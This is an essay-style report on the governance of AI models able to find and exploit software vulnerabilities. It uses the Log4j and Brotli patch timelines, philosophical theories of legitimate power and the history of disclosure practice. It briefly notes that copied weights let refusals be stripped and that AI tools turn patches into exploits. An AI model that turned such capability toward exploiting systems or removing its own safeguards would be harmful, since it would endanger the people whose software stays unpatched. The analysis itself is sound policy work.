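# Who should hold AI that can break into most software

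## What the capability is and what holding it means

Nearly all software contains mistakes, and some let an outsider read, change or take over someone else's computer. Finding such a mistake used to take a skilled person weeks. In 2026 AI models began to do it quickly and cheaply, across most of the software people rely on. In April the AI company Anthropic announced, in *Project Glasswing* (2026), that its new model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic decided not to offer the model to the public, but gave access to a group of large companies and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair their code.

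Anthropic may never have been the only company with this capability, and if it was, it wasn't for long. According to Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos, and anyone could already use GPT-5.5. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, reads the official tests differently and puts Mythos Preview well ahead of every model then public. On either reading, the question of who should have such a tool concerns more than one company.

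There are four main candidates to hold this capability. Private developers build the models and already control them, so they keep the capability unless somebody takes it away. Intelligence agencies collected secret software flaws long before AI could find them, and could use the models to spy and to protect their own country's systems. Several states could hold the capability jointly through international bodies. The fourth candidate is everyone, in which case developers would release the models quickly and widely so that no small group has an advantage over the rest.

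### One flaw, from discovery to repair

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that lets someone do what its owner did not permit. An exploit is a program or method that uses a vulnerability to gain control or information. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. One of the best-documented examples of how the three fit together involves Log4j, a free component that keeps a running log of what a program does.

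Log4j is a library, a ready-made component that programmers build into their own software so they don't have to write the same code again. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit, and developers have put it into thousands of other packages. In its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel the US government set up to study major incidents, reconstructed what went wrong.

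The flaw entered Log4j in July 2013 with a new way of looking up data. Someone outside the project requested the feature and supplied the code, which the maintainers reviewed and accepted. From then on, an attacker who could get chosen text into a program's log could make the machine run the attacker's own code. On 24 November 2021, more than eight years later, a security engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba emailed Apache the report that led to a repair. Until then the flaw was a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about and so has not patched.

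For the next sixteen days the maintainers knew about the flaw but most users did not. Apache put a fix into its public code on 5 December and published a trial version the next day, without announcing a security problem. On 9 December BoundaryX, a Chinese security firm, posted a partly obscured picture of an exploit on the messaging service WeChat. Apache then released the finished patch early, on 10 December. A patch shows a careful reader where the mistake was, and the Cyber Safety Review Board thought it a reasonable guess, though one it could not verify, that BoundaryX learned of the flaw because somebody had worked it out from the trial version.

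Attackers moved fast. One technology company saw a jump in scanning for vulnerable machines less than two hours after publication, and within five days the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare counted 400 attempts a second. Defenders were slower because every company that had built Log4j into a product had to update the product, and every customer then had to install the update. Nobody had a list of where Log4j was, so organisations began by searching their own systems. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours on the problem. Researchers then found more flaws in Log4j, and Apache issued three further upgrades, so people who had patched promptly had to patch again.

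The damage was smaller than many experts had feared. The Board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure, but this is limited reassurance because it also found that no authoritative source tracks exploitation. It called the flaw endemic and expected vulnerable copies to survive for a decade or longer, a forecast that is holding up so far. *Exploring Unnecessary Risk*, by the software company Sonatype, found that developers downloaded Log4j nearly 300 million times from one public store of components in 2025. About 13% of those downloads still contained the flaw, although safe versions had been available for almost four years.

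The time between a patch's release and its installation matters more now, because AI can be used to exploit the flaw before the patch is installed. A flaw patched in October 2026 shows the current pace. It was in Brotli, Google's library for compressing web pages, and was discovered using Codex Security, an OpenAI tool, according to OpenSourceMalware's *CVE-2026-111497 Brotli Bug Reaches Far Beyond Node.js* (2026). Google released a patch on 21 October, as did Node.js, a system that runs many web servers. But each program that uses Brotli has its own copy, which must be updated separately (The Hacker News, *Brotli Decoder Flaw Behind Node.js RCE Also Affects Bun, Python*, 2026). On 24 October there were no reports of attacks. Three days later CISA, the US agency for civilian cyber security, added Brotli to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are using, according to the Japanese outlet Security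 NEXT (*「Brotli」や「Adobe Commerce」「Magento」の脆弱性悪用を確認*, 2026). Federal civilian agencies had until 10 November to install the Node.js patch (Rojas, *CISA sets November 10 deadline for high-severity Node.js flaw*, 2026).

Confirmed attacks came six days after the patch, and the government's deadline came fourteen days after that. Even a diligent administrator could leave a system vulnerable. A running program keeps the old copy of Brotli until it restarts, and several older versions of Node.js received no patch, according to *Broccoli2Shell* (2026), an anonymous guide to the repair.

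Attackers can take less than six days. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* reports that attacks began within hours after the makers of React, a popular toolkit for building websites, disclosed a severe flaw in December 2025. Japan's incident-response centre, JPCERT/CC, described a case in which several separate attackers exploited the flaw within a short time, in *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026). By November 2026, Google had found an AI tool designed to read security patches and write exploits from them, according to Laurente-Ticong's *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (2026). People can now automate work that may have required a sharp-eyed reader in the Log4j case.

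Keeping a flaw secret before it is patched also gives less protection than it used to. In InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn scattered public clues about a flaw into a working exploit, so open-source projects have to patch and release faster. The Log4j maintainers left such a clue when they fixed the code in public.

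### Why the same search serves attack and defence

According to Mosk, when someone gives Mythos Preview a program and a short instruction, the model reads the code, guesses where it might fail, tests those guesses, and returns a report with a working exploit. These steps are the same whether the person reading the report intends to fix the flaw or use it in an attack. A defender wants the exploit as much as an attacker does, because it proves that the flaw is real and gives the programmer something to test the patch against.

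Anthropic says the abilities that make its model dangerous in the wrong hands also make it valuable for repairing software. A developer can train a model to refuse suspicious requests, or put a filter in front of it, but a hospital's security team and a thief may send the same request, word for word. That is a reason to check the person as well as the request. Since October 2026, Anthropic has offered security professionals three tiers of access, with looser filters for those who qualify.

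After finding a flaw, a defender has to get a patch written, released and installed on every machine that matters, while an attacker needs only one machine that hasn't been patched. But the software's maker can search the code before anyone else has seen it, and one patch closes the flaw for everybody who installs it. Which of these effects is larger is an empirical question, and raw counts of flaws do not settle it. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that monthly disclosures doubled in 2026, and that half of the flaws AI discovered let an attacker run code on a distant machine. These figures cover only disclosed flaws, and an attacker who finds a flaw has a strong reason to keep it secret.

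### What "universal" leaves out

A universal exploitation capability is the ability to find and exploit a flaw in most of the software in use. Nobody fully has it, but the models of 2026 come close enough to make it a useful idealisation for thinking about power, as a frictionless surface is for thinking about motion.

Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and another in video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. In November an OpenAI system reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, and produced working exploits for 948 of them, as The Hacker News reported in *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026). The run cost $1.2 million, or roughly $1,300 per exploit.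 That rate is very high by earlier standards, though 45% of the flaws were left without an exploit. The 948 exploits also work by turning an ordinary user's account into full control of the machine, so an attacker would first need some way in.

A journalist with no coding experience took six hours and two free AI models to find a critical flaw in an add-on that more than 40,000 websites use. *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) is a participant's account of the search. The case shows how little the user now needs to know. But a website add-on is presumably much easier to break into than an operating system, so the case is not evidence that free models match the restricted ones.

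Even at the ideal limit, the capability would not give its holder power over every computer. An exploit has trouble reaching a machine with no network connection, for example, because the attacker needs a physical route to it, such as a person carrying a memory stick. Perfect control over the capability would also leave possible attacks that need no software flaw, such as logging in with a stolen password or persuading an employee over the phone to hand over a password or move money.

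The other large omission is active defenders. In a well-run organisation, people watch the network and can cut off an intruder even after an exploit has worked. In a test by the AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete every step of a mock break-in at a company, but Mosk notes that the test networks had no active defenders.

### Weights, access and findings

The holder of the capability is whoever controls it and decides who may use it and for what. The capability involves three separate things to control.

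The first is the model's weights, the large file of numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers and, with some skill, remove its refusals. If a developer publishes the file, the model is called open-weight, and anyone can download a copy that the developer can't take back. Access is permission to use a model running on someone else's computers, whose owner can monitor, limit or end that use. Findings are the flaws the model discovers. Because a finding is only information, anyone who receives it can pass it on. It becomes less valuable to attackers as people install the patch, a process that has taken years for Log4j.

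A model's weights, access to it, and its findings can easily be held by different parties. Anthropic keeps the weights of Mythos Preview, and the American bank JPMorganChase is one of the companies with access. Suppose the bank had been able to use such a model on its own systems in 2021 and had found the flaw in Log4j. The bank would then have held a finding relevant to hundreds of millions of devices, without having a copy of the model. If a law had required the bank to notify a ministry, a government would also have held the finding, without the weights or access to the model.

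The ministry in the example is real. China requires companies to report flaws, and the Cyber Safety Review Board worried that enforcement of its laws could give the Chinese government serious vulnerabilities before anyone had patched them. In the actual case, the Chinese government told the Board that Alibaba had notified the ministry on 13 December 2021, three days after the patch. The Board also asked about press reports that China had punished Alibaba, but received no answer. So a state could collect findings from companies this way, but the record doesn't show that the Chinese government had this one early.

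A smaller case from 2026 shows the separation. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a library that encrypts data. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-RSSMAMA7*, the published record of the finding, Anthropic analysed the flaw and sealed its report, and a different firm, Calif, informed the maintainer. So for a time, three organisations knew about the flaw, but only one of them maintained the software.

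The distinction between holding the model's weights and holding its findings affects every proposal about who should be in charge. A government that wants the findings does not need to seize the weights. A company can guard its weights perfectly and still lose control of what its customers discover. An international body could receive and pass on findings without having a model, which would be far easier to set up than joint ownership of the weights. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body, with members from business and government, might eventually take over large security projects of this sort, but it did not propose giving that body the model.

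### People who never dealt with the holder

Unlike most products, an AI that can break into most software affects many people besides its buyers, because software is shared. The wolfSSL library protects data on about 5 billion devices and apps, including routers and military systems, according to Hackread's *wolfSSL Vulnerability Hits IoT, Routers and Military Systems, Update to 5.9.1 Now*. Few home router owners have probably heard of wolfSSL, let alone Calif, but their routers' safety depends on what whoever finds a flaw in the library decides to do with it.

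If the holder keeps the flaw secret, the router stays open to the holder and to anyone else who finds the same flaw. If the holder publishes it at once, attackers and the maintainer learn of it together, and the router's owner is exposed until a patch arrives. Telling the maintainer privately is usually better for owners, but the patch then reveals the flaw to attackers, and owners who install it late or whose device no longer receives updates may be worse off than before. The order in which a holder searches also matters, because a company that examines its customers' software first leaves flaws in other software in place for longer.

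At present, whoever finds a software flaw largely sets the rules for disclosing it. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), for instance, sets out how the company reports flaws in other people's software. It commits OpenAI to cooperating with software makers and maintainers, which is sensible because they can write a patch. People who use the software, such as the owner of a router, are not party to the policy.

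## What makes power over others legitimate

The owner of a router does not choose which company or agency finds a flaw in it, and cannot dismiss the finder for handling the flaw badly. Political philosophers have argued for more than three centuries about when one party may hold this kind of power over another. They wrote mostly about states, so their arguments need some adjustment to apply to a company or agency that has found a software flaw.

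*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two meanings of "legitimate". An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense when people widely believe that it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense when it really does have that right. A survey could establish sociological legitimacy, but the question of who should hold AI that can break into most software is about normative legitimacy, which has to be established by argument.

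### Power held on trust

The English philosopher John Locke, in *Two Treatises of Government* (1690), begins with people who have no government. They are naturally free and equal, with no authority over one another, and each may punish those who harm others. But their freedom is insecure because they lack a settled law, an impartial judge and often the strength to carry out a just sentence. They therefore agree to give their power to punish to a common authority. No rational person would agree to this to become worse off, so the authority's power extends no further than the common good. Locke calls this power "fiduciary", meaning that it is held in trust for a purpose. A holder who betrays that purpose forfeits the power, which returns to the people who gave it.

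In the *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke argues that the people decide whether those who hold power have betrayed their trust, just as anyone who appoints a deputy may dismiss one. He denies that this would cause constant rebellion, because people put up with a great deal and rise up only when a long series of abuses makes the rulers' design plain. He also thinks they may act before a tyranny is complete, because a right to escape it is worthless if they can use it only once they are fully under its control. Both parts of this answer are hard to apply when the holder of an AI keeps software flaws secret, because people cannot judge conduct they never see, and the first visible sign of a betrayal may be a successful attack.

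The usual objection to Locke is that hardly anyone has ever consented to a government. Locke replied that people tacitly consent by living in its territory. Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, agrees with Locke on most points but finds this reply inadequate, because people in a neglected district may receive nothing from the state that claims authority over them.

A less familiar difficulty, and one that matters more for software, is that foreigners have no trustee to dismiss. According to the *Second Treatise of Government*, a political community remains in the state of nature with everyone outside it. Its dealings with foreigners depend so much on what the foreigners do that fixed laws can't direct those dealings well, so Locke leaves them largely to the prudence of whoever is in charge. Natural law still forbids harming foreigners without cause.

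The German sociologist Max Weber argued in his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation* that the state must be defined by its means, physical force, rather than its ends. He defined it as a community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. On this view, anyone else may use force only as far as the state permits. Whether breaking into computers counts as force is debatable, but it plausibly does when the computer runs a hospital's drug pumps. If so, a private company would need the state's permission to do it.

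Weber explained legitimacy through people's belief in it. Simmons objects that a state could then become legitimate by indoctrinating its subjects, or because they were badly misinformed. People often come to feel obliged to whoever has irresistible power over them, but that feeling does not give the powerful a right to that power. Weber's definition also applies only within a state's borders, while one exploit can work on machines in every country. A government's permission can make an intrusion lawful at home without giving the owner of a machine abroad any reason to accept it.

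### Rule by those who know best

Few voters can read code, which is one reason to leave decisions about software flaws to experts. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), the political scientist Robert Dahl examined the same proposal for decisions about the atomic bomb. He called rule by a qualified minority "guardianship" and wrote that guardians would need moral knowledge of what the public good is, practical knowledge of how to achieve it, and virtue, meaning the ability and will to pursue it.

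Technical training supplies only the practical knowledge. A weapons scientist can predict what a warhead would do to a city but may know no better than other people when it is acceptable to threaten to destroy one. An engineer can establish that an exploit works, but whether a spy agency's gain is worth leaving hospitals open to attack is a moral question. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Nuclear Weapons Are Not Only a Threat to Our Survival but Democracy* notes in its summary of Dahl that guardianship also conflicts with the principle that citizens are equals.

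But democracy may do no better. Dahl himself wrote in 1953 that democratic processes "do not operate effectively with respect to atomic energy policy" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2016). Voters can't weigh a secret, and debating an unpatched flaw in public would also inform attackers. So Dahl's argument counts against giving experts the last word, but doesn't show how the public could have it. A partial solution is for voters or their representatives to set rules in advance. For example, they can decide how long an agency may keep a flaw in medical software secret, even if they don't know of any particular flaw.

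The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave expertise a more limited role. The puzzle for Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, is how subjecting one person's will to another's could ever be justified. His "service conception" holds that authority should serve the people who obey it, and that its orders should rest on reasons that already apply to them. Under his "normal justification thesis", the authority is justified if they would act on those reasons better by following its orders than by relying on their own judgement. *The Service Conception*, a later discussion of Raz, lists this thesis as one of several conditions, so it isn't enough by itself.

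Suppose a national cyber security agency tells a hospital administrator to install a patch tonight. The administrator already has good reason to protect patients, and the agency knows more about who is attacking. If obeying would protect the patients better than acting on the administrator's own assessment, the thesis supports the agency's authority over patching. It doesn't give the agency authority over the hospital's staffing, which the agency knows nothing about.

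Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, objects that good results can't fully explain why democratic decisions have authority. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* also rejects Raz's thesis as a test for democracies. A committee of engineers might write a better law on software flaws than a parliament, but only the parliament gives citizens a share in the decision, including those whose side loses the vote.

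Raz's theory also requires that people be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. Placani's *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* bases a criticism of the whole theory on this condition. The administrator can check the record of an agency that publishes warnings, but not the record of one that collects flaws and keeps them secret. A secretive agency also doesn't give the hospital orders, so Raz's thesis doesn't strictly apply to it. But we can still use his comparison to ask whether the people affected would do better, for reasons they themselves have, with this holder than without it.

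### When the holder is kind

The philosopher Philip Pettit would still object to a holder that easily passes Raz's comparison and never uses a flaw against an innocent person. He defends a republican idea of freedom, going back to Rome, in which a person is free only if nobody else has an uncontrolled power to interfere with them. The standard example is a slave who may do almost anything, but only because a kind master allows it. If freedom were merely the absence of interference, this slave would be free, which is absurd. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) holds that any degree of domination by such a power reduces a person's freedom to some extent.

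An agency that keeps a working exploit for a hospital's systems dominates the hospital even if it never uses the exploit. Better intentions on the agency's part would not change this, but a legal limit that somebody could enforce on the hospital's behalf would at least reduce the domination.

Some critics think this standard is impossible to meet. Any group of neighbours could combine against one person, so on Pettit's definition everyone would be permanently unfree. Republicans answer that only individuals and organised groups can dominate, not every group that might form. The objection is stronger for software. When a journalist with no coding experience can find a critical flaw using free models, many individuals have the power to interfere on their own, and controlling one agency does less to make the hospital free. The philosopher Niko Kolodny raised a different objection in 2023, questioning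 whether freedom in this sense should count for so much in deciding what a state owes its citizens.

Simmons separates two judgements that Raz's approach tends to treat as one. Justifying an institution means showing that it is good to have, while establishing its legitimacy means showing that it has a right over particular people. A company may be efficient, generous and useful and still have no right to make a stranger its customer and bill them. Only some dealing between the company and the stranger could create that right, normally the stranger's consent. Simmons thinks the same is true of states. Because no actual state has enough free consent, he concludes that no existing state is legitimate, though some do enough good to deserve support.

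Simmons also judges single acts separately from the legitimacy of whoever performs them. On this view, anyone may restrain a rapist, and even the Nazi government was justified in punishing rape. Similarly, a party with no right to hold an exploitation capability might be justified in using it once, for example to stop an attack in progress.

Immanuel Kant makes the most serious argument against Simmons's position. Kant argued that nobody's rights are secure without common laws, so everyone has a duty to enter a political society, and a person who stays outside wrongs the others. A state would then need no individual consent. Simmons replies that states can protect their willing members without forcing everybody to join. This reply is less convincing for computer networks, because one office that ignores every security rule can become the attackers' route to its neighbours. Fives, in *Authority,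 Plurality, and Anarchist Scepticism*, offers a different correction, arguing that authority can have several grounds, including consent and distributive justice. If consent from most of the people affected were the only ground, all four candidates would fail, leaving little basis for comparing them.

### Institutions that no electorate created

Buchanan and Keohane set a less demanding standard of legitimacy than Simmons does. They write about bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the UN Security Council, which no world electorate chose but whose rules affect people in many countries. States disagree about what justice requires but still need institutions to coordinate their actions. If each state insisted on an institution it considered perfectly just, no institution would get enough support to work. A standard of legitimacy should therefore be less demanding than justice, but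 it must appeal to more than self-interest.

They reject several simpler standards. The consent of all states isn't an adequate standard, because a tyranny has no legitimate authority to pass on, and requiring unanimity would give tyrannies a veto. The consent of democracies counts for more, but weak democracies often can't risk refusing, officials make many decisions that voters barely influence, and democratic governments tend to neglect foreigners. Global democracy would need a worldwide political community, which doesn't exist.

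Their own standard combines several conditions. Democratic states should continue to consent to the institution. It must not persist in violating basic human rights. It must deliver benefits, and no feasible alternative should offer significantly greater ones. Its conduct must match its stated procedures and goals, which they call integrity. It must also give outsiders enough information to challenge how it works and whom it answers to.

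Two cases explain why the requirements are so strict. In the 1990s, the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme let Iraq sell oil to pay for food while under sanctions. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein's circle, and UN overseers did not follow their own accountability procedures. The World Bank, by contrast, has traditionally been highly accountable to its biggest donors, but this did not ensure that the people affected by its rules had a say.

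Schaffer (2010), in *The politics of legitimacy in international institutions*, objects that Buchanan and Keohane treat political conflicts as if they came from a lack of information. The objection applies well to software, since an agency and a hospital could agree on every fact about a flaw and still want opposite things done with it. Schaffer adds that powerful states shape institutions to suit themselves, and that Buchanan and Keohane's conditions for legitimacy are best read as a list of values that often clash and can't be measured on a common scale.

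### Five tests

These arguments suggest five tests for anyone who holds AI that can break into most software. The grouping is this report's own.

| Test | Question |
|---|---|
| Authorisation | Who gave the holder this power, and who can withdraw it? |
| Benefit | Does the holder do better than the feasible alternatives? |
| Integrity | Does the holder do what it says, and keep the capability safe? |
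| Accountability | Who can check the holder and punish it? |
| Contestability | Can the people exposed, including foreigners, object and be heard? |

The idea of authorisation comes from Locke's view that power is held in trust, and from Simmons's warning that doing good does not create a right to power over others. A state's permission, in Weber's sense, is one form of authorisation, but it covers only the people on whose behalf that state can act.

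The benefit test combines Raz's comparison with a similar one in Buchanan and Keohane. Dahl's discussion of guardians gives a reason not to let technical skill settle the test, since somebody has to decide what counts as a benefit and for whom. Integrity is Buchanan and Keohane's term. Here it also covers safekeeping, because a thief can use a stolen exploit as well as its original holder can.

Buchanan and Keohane also divide accountability into three parts: a standard of conduct, information about whether the holder meets it, and someone who can penalize the holder if it doesn't. Contestability addresses the problem of Pettit's kind master and the absence of any remedy for foreigners in Locke's account. It differs from accountability because a holder may be strictly accountable to its own parliament while the people it endangers live in other countries.

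A holder can do better or worse on each test, but the ban on persistent violations of basic human rights is a minimum. Careful record-keeping would not make a government legitimate if it used exploits to hunt dissidents.

### A flaw in hospital software

In a hypothetical case, hospitals in forty countries use the same program to control drug pumps. An intelligence agency in one of these countries finds a flaw that would let an outsider read records and change doses. As far as the agency knows, nobody else has found it. A military hospital in a hostile country also uses the program, and the agency could enter its network to learn how many soldiers are wounded. The agency wants to keep the flaw secret for a year.

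At home, the agency has some authorisation, because parliament created it, pays for it and could abolish it. But parliament approved intelligence work in general and may never have thought about drug pumps, so the public has little influence on this decision. In the other thirty-nine countries, nobody has authorised the agency to do anything.

To assess the benefit, the agency should compare keeping the flaw secret with reporting it to the program's maker. If it reports the flaw, it loses the intelligence, and attackers could study the patch and attack hospitals that install it late. If it keeps the flaw secret, every hospital, including those at home, stays vulnerable to the next person who finds it. The better choice depends on what the intelligence is worth, how likely a second discovery is, and whose interests count. A patient in a neutral country bears the risk and gets nothing from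 the intelligence. If that patient counts as much as anyone else, a year's secrecy is hard to defend unless the intelligence would prevent a much larger harm.

Suppose the agency has publicly promised to report flaws in medical equipment. Keeping this one secret would break that promise, which is a clear failure of integrity. Even without a promise, the agency would have to store the exploit where nobody could steal it, and outsiders could not verify that it had done so.

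A judge or a parliamentary committee with security clearance could hold the agency accountable. The reviewers would need a rule to apply, the facts of each case, and the power to order disclosure or punish a breach. A yearly total of the flaws the agency keeps secret would not be enough, because it would count a flaw in a drug pump the same as a flaw in a video game.

The agency does worst on contestability, because hospitals can't object to a decision they don't know about. The government could appoint an advocate with a duty to argue for them, including foreign hospitals, in the closed review. This might well produce better decisions, but the hospitals wouldn't choose the advocate or hear the argument.

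If the agency instead told the maker within days, most of these results would improve. Every hospital could install a patch, the agency would keep its promise, and outsiders could later examine its conduct. The agency would still have no authorisation abroad. Under Simmons's distinction, the report would be justified even though the agency had no right to rule the people it helped.

### Secrecy and other conflicts

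Each person who can check the agency could also leak the flaw, so adding overseers makes the flaw harder to keep secret. Buchanan and Keohane favour openness in such conflicts but allow exceptions. They argue that further public discussion can correct the harm done by too much transparency, but that there is "no democratic response to secret action by bureaucracies" that don't answer to the public.

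Their argument fails for the details of an unpatched flaw, because discussion can't take an exploit back once an attacker has it. It works much better for how a government handles flaws. A government can publish its rules for keeping flaws, how many it keeps, its time limits and which bodies decide, without helping attackers much. It can usually publish the flaw itself once most people have installed the patch. So the need for secrecy is narrow and should be temporary. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds information to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic examine the car. The comparison is fair to an agency that hides even its rules, but not to one that hides a flaw for a week while the software's maker writes a patch.

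Authorisation can also conflict with benefit. Asking forty governments for permission would leave the hospitals exposed in the meantime, and one of those governments might use the flaw itself. The holder with the best model may also have the weakest claim to authority. Buchanan and Keohane accept that an institution without integrity could still be legitimate if it protected basic rights and the alternatives were worse. This exception is reasonable, but any holder will be tempted to claim it, and a secretive holder controls much of the evidence about the alternatives.

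### Whether anyone may hold it

If every candidate does badly on some test, perhaps nobody should have the capability. In *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), Elaine Scarry, a Harvard professor of aesthetics, argues that nobody should have nuclear weapons. She calls them "out-of-ratio weapons", meaning, according to a Publishers Weekly review of the book, weapons that let one person or a small group kill millions.

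Scarry reads the US Constitution as dividing the power to make war, since Congress must declare war and the Second Amendment distributes arms across the population. Nuclear weapons bypass both checks because the president alone can order a first strike, a power that Kirkus Reviews calls far greater than anything earlier absolute rulers imagined. They also defeat the basic purpose of the social contract, which is to prevent people from injuring one another. Scarry argues for abolishing the weapons because oversight can't solve these problems. In Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* (2014), she says the biggest danger is the belief that anyone's possession of them is "legitimate".

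van Buuren, in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, reaches a related conclusion by a more gradual route. Some of the conflict between nuclear weapons and democracy is avoidable, including secrecy and the excessive concentration of power in the executive. But van Buuren finds that no view of what nuclear strategy requires makes the weapons sufficiently compatible with democracy.

Applied to software, Scarry's argument would exclude all four candidates. A company, an agency, or an international body like the one the United States proposed for atomic energy in 1946 would have power over millions of people who could neither consent nor respond. Giving everyone the capability would not restore the ratio either, because each user could still reach a vast number of machines.

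There is a good practical objection to abolition. *Bomb Control*, a review of Scarry's book in Issues in Science and Technology, asks how abolition could come about, and that question is harder for AI models. Inspectors can count warheads and watch a government dismantle them, but a model's weights are easy to copy, and more than one developer can already build a model of this kind. If the cautious holders gave theirs up, whoever ignored the ban would still have the capability. The software flaws would also remain, and defenders would have lost a way to find them. Unlike nuclear weapons, these models can also be used for repair, since finding a way into a hospital's systems identifies what the hospital needs to fix.

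This reply supports searching for flaws and reporting them. It gives much less support to keeping a working exploit for drug pumps, because the holder could report the flaw instead. A holder can give up a finding and still keep the model, so a law could forbid anyone to keep findings about certain kinds of flaws without banning the search for them. Scarry could then be right about some findings, even if she were wrong about the capability as a whole.

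## Public release of software flaws, 1988 to 2014

Publishing software flaws was the first widely practised alternative to leaving them with whoever found them, and it began as a protest against secrecy.

### From confidential reports to Bugtraq

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself across the early internet and disabled thousands of machines. The US Defense Department's research agency responded by setting up a coordinating centre, CERT, at Carnegie Mellon University. Anyone who found a flaw could report it to CERT, which told the software's maker in confidence and normally published an advisory once a patch existed. At first the maker had no deadline, so if it never wrote a patch, its customers might never learn of the flaw.

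Administrators also complained about the advisories. An article from USENIX, an association of computing professionals, said they were often too vague to help anyone fix the problem and called open communication between finders and makers "more of a myth than anything". In 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a mailing list where subscribers posted the details of flaws, sometimes with working exploits. Publishing a flaw to everyone at once, whether or not a patch exists, is called full disclosure.

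The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007), defended publishing flaws on economic grounds. A flaw harms users much more than it harms the software's maker, so the maker has little reason to pay for a repair. According to Schneier, researchers first sent details privately, and companies ignored them or threatened to sue. When researchers then announced flaws without giving details, companies dismissed the flaws as theoretical. Companies began to repair their software routinely only when researchers published the full details, because a quick patch was the one way to get some good publicity.

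Schneier also argued that secrecy prevents people from judging their own risk. Full disclosure does fairly well on accountability and contestability because a hospital that learns of a flaw in its drug pumps can disconnect them, complain to the maker or buy a different product. It does worse on authorisation because patients didn't appoint the person who posts the flaw, and the hospital can't object until attackers have read the post too.

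The people who published flaws also had something to gain. *Wearing Many Hats*, Goerzen and Coleman's history of hackers in the 1990s, describes full disclosure as one way members of the computer underground established themselves as employable security experts. Schneier could still be right about companies, but this is a reason to look for evidence from people with less at stake.

### The case against publication

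In July 2001 the Code Red worm infected hundreds of thousands of web servers through a flaw that Microsoft had patched a month earlier. That October Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called publishing the details of such flaws "information anarchy". Schneier reported in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (2001) that Culp claimed everyone would be safer if researchers kept the details to themselves and stopped arming attackers. Published details can save an attacker work, but Culp's proposal did not address owners' failure to install available patches, which had allowed Code Red to spread.

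Marcus Ranum, a designer of early firewalls, called disclosure a marketing ploy that had created a grey market in exploits, according to smcalearney's 2007 Bugtraq notice *seeking comments on disclosure articles*. The slides *social factors affecting security* blamed the way full disclosure was practised for "hordes of script kiddiez", people who run attacks they could not have written.

Eric Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), asked whether the search for flaws reduces attacks at all, even when researchers tell the maker first. If a well-meaning researcher finds a flaw, the maker publishes it along with a patch, and attacks on unpatched machines begin. If an attacker finds it, a period of private attacks comes first, followed by the same public ones. But if the researcher says nothing, perhaps nobody will ever find the flaw again, and then there are no attacks.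 Disclosure therefore reduces expected losses only if

*p* × (private losses + public losses) > public losses,

where *p* is the probability that an attacker would otherwise find the flaw. If private losses are a tenth of public losses, *p* has to be above 91%.

Rescorla estimated *p* indirectly. If researchers are using up a program's limited stock of flaws, they should find fewer as the program ages. Rescorla examined 1,391 flaws from a US government database and looked closely at four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1. The rate of discovery did not reliably fall in any of the four. If the stock were nearly inexhaustible, researchers would be unlikely to find any particular flaw twice, so publishing it would mostly create attacks that would not otherwise have happened.

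The reading of the data most favourable to disclosure gave flaws a half-life of roughly three years (the paper gives both two and a half and three and a half). Even then, delaying an attack has some value, because later losses count for less than immediate ones. At a discount rate of 3% a year, disclosure was worthwhile only if a flaw discovered by an attacker led to losses about 12% greater than one discovered by a researcher. Rescorla thought this unlikely, because widespread secret attacks would soon expose the flaw anyway.

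The argument depends on people finding flaws in random order. Thor Lancelot Simon objected on a cryptography mailing list that different people tend to find the same ones. Rescorla replied that the question was open and understudied, and governments that keep flaws secret still argue about it. In the same discussion, Arnold Reinhold told Rescorla that organised criminals and hostile governments were probably collecting flaws for later use. If so, a lack of visible attacks would be poor evidence that a flaw was still unknown.

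Ozment, a computer scientist at Cambridge, found that reports of flaws in old code in the OpenBSD operating system declined over time, although in a larger data set the decline started later and was slower than first thought. So in at least one carefully maintained system, repair seems to reduce the number of remaining flaws. Rescorla also left out the pressure that publicity puts on software makers, for lack of good data, and Schneier's case centred on that pressure.

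### Deadlines as a compromise

Coordinated disclosure means telling the maker about a flaw first and publishing it after a patch or a deadline. CERT moved towards this in 2000 by giving makers 45 days before it published. Microsoft and others called the practice "responsible disclosure", which implied that anyone who published sooner was irresponsible. Microsoft later dropped the name. Schneier accepted the compromise but thought it worked only while full disclosure remained a threat. A company that knows a researcher will never publish is under as little pressure to fix the flaw as it was before Bugtraq.

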